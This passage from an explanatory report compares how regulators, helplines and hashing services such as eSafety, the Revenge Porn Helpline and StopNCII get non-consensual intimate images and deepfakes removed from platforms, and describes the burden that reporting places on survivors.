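She thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable target. It is unclear whether any platform has met it. Snap's latest figures and Microsoft's intimate-image figures end in December 2025, before the duty began, and Reddit's latest report covers only its first six weeks. The first reports covering a full half-year under the Act should appear in 2027.

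### People who file for the victim

Australia's eSafety Commissioner takes up individual cases, accepting reports from people shown in intimate images, including altered ones. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, it can order a platform, a web host or the person who posted the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours, and can seek civil penalties from anyone who refuses. In July 2026, eSafety reported a 98% success rate in getting intimate content taken down.

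That figure doesn't show how long the removals took or how often the regulator had to use its powers. Sometimes the regulator only tells a platform about a complaint, without issuing an order. It used to call this an "informal request" but now calls it a "complaint notification", to make clear that the message is not a direction to act, according to eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026). Platforms that receive one still know that the regulator can fine people.

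The regulator also handles the systems behind the pictures separately from individual pictures. During the Grok episode, it sought information from X and xAI under rules that require services to detect and remove unlawful material. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) notes that the regulator can seek removal of particular images of adults under other powers. An Australian woman can therefore ask for help with her own picture before the investigation of X ends.

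Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which the charity SWGfL runs and the Home Office funds, has no power to order removals. Its staff find copies with reverse image searches and report them to the platforms by hand, according to BBC's *Revenge porn victim 'constantly paranoid' after topless images shared online* (2025). In 2025 the helpline reported 20,841 images, a third more than the year before, and got 94% removed. The rate was 90.9% in 2024, according to SWGfL's *Record Surge in Intimate Image Abuse Reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline*, which also records that the helpline had reported more than 412,000 images since 2015, 387,000 of which were removed.

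The Helpline's 94% and the regulator's 98% are too close, and too loosely defined, to show what legal power adds. A more interesting comparison is with X, which in 2024 ignored 25 reports making much the same complaint as the Helpline's, that somebody had shared an intimate image without consent. The Helpline's staff know the procedures, and platforms know the Helpline, which may explain much of the difference. The Helpline also reports to many platforms, some of them quicker to act than X, and the images it reports show real people.

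Tumblr's records also suggest that a platform may apply an existing rule more reliably when an official sender asks. Tumblr removed material after 98% of 269 takedown demands from governments and courts, always because the material broke its own rules. This is weak support, because most of the demands came from Russia and Tumblr doesn't describe what they concerned.

The Helpline's rate covers only images that its staff could find, which leaves out most of what circulates in private chats. It is also of little use for judging removals for men. The service reported an average of 10.9 images for each woman and 0.13 for each man, probably because many men contact it when a criminal gang has threatened to publish pictures but has not yet done so.

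British children can report a nude picture of themselves by sending it to Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the children's charity NSPCC. Analysts hash the picture and seek its removal. IWF staff act promptly on each new case because the child often faces a live threat, according to the foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove*.

South Korea's government has funded a support centre for victims of digital sex crimes since 2018. Its staff search for copies, ask sites to delete them and keep checking whether they return. It is the only one of these services designed mainly to deal with material that reappears. The centre appears to have no published success rate to compare with the British and Australian ones. Much of the abuse in South Korea happens on Telegram, where staff may not be able to see it. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital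 sexual violence in the country, cites a 2025 news report about a Telegram group that sexually exploited 200 people.

#### StopNCII and shared hashes

StopNCII.org, which SWGfL also runs, tries to block a picture before anyone has to report it. An adult selects the image on their own phone or computer, and the software makes a hash there, so the image never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with what their users upload. Bing checks its image search results against the hashes. This is especially useful to someone whose ex-partner is threatening to post a picture, since no removal law applies until the picture is posted.

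By November 2025, people had used StopNCII.org to protect two million images in more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. The number of images had almost doubled in a year, and Bluesky had just joined the service. An image counts as protected once its hash is on the list, whether or not any company has found a match, so the two million cannot be compared with the Helpline's removals.

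The service helps less against sexual deepfakes, because the woman with the selfie would need a copy of every fake the stranger makes. Sites that exist to host deepfakes like these also have no reason to join.

### What reporting costs survivors

Most of these services exist because it is hard for people to file requests on their own. The Applied Social Media Lab found that the reporting systems it studied were burdensome, unclear and liable to re-traumatise people. Most platforms left a reported picture up while they reviewed the complaint, rather than hiding it until they decided. This hardly affects the removal rate, but it lets more people see the picture.

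Li Qiwei, who led the experiment on X, argues that the Take It Down Act leaves this burden unchanged. She told UMSI that survivors are still "searching for their own abusive content, documenting it, submitting reports", and then start again when the picture appears on a new site. At the Revenge Porn Helpline's average of 10.9 images per woman and five minutes a form, the reports alone would take almost an hour.

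Her interview study with Kennon and other colleagues, published in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, describes what this was like for 13 survivors. They had to fit complicated abuse, often by someone they knew, into forms with a few fixed categories. Many could not tell what happened to their reports. The researchers call the result institutional betrayal, a term from psychology for the harm done when an institution fails someone who depends on it. Survivors depend on the platform because it hosts the abuse, holds the evidence and alone decides whether the picture stays.

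A woman who wants the police or a court to act must save the picture, its web address and the poster's account name before the platform deletes them, even though she wants the picture gone.

Thirteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and people who had an easy removal may be less likely to volunteer for a study. But the interviews help in interpreting the published rates, because no company's figures count it as a failure when someone abandons the form halfway or gives up after one unanswered report.
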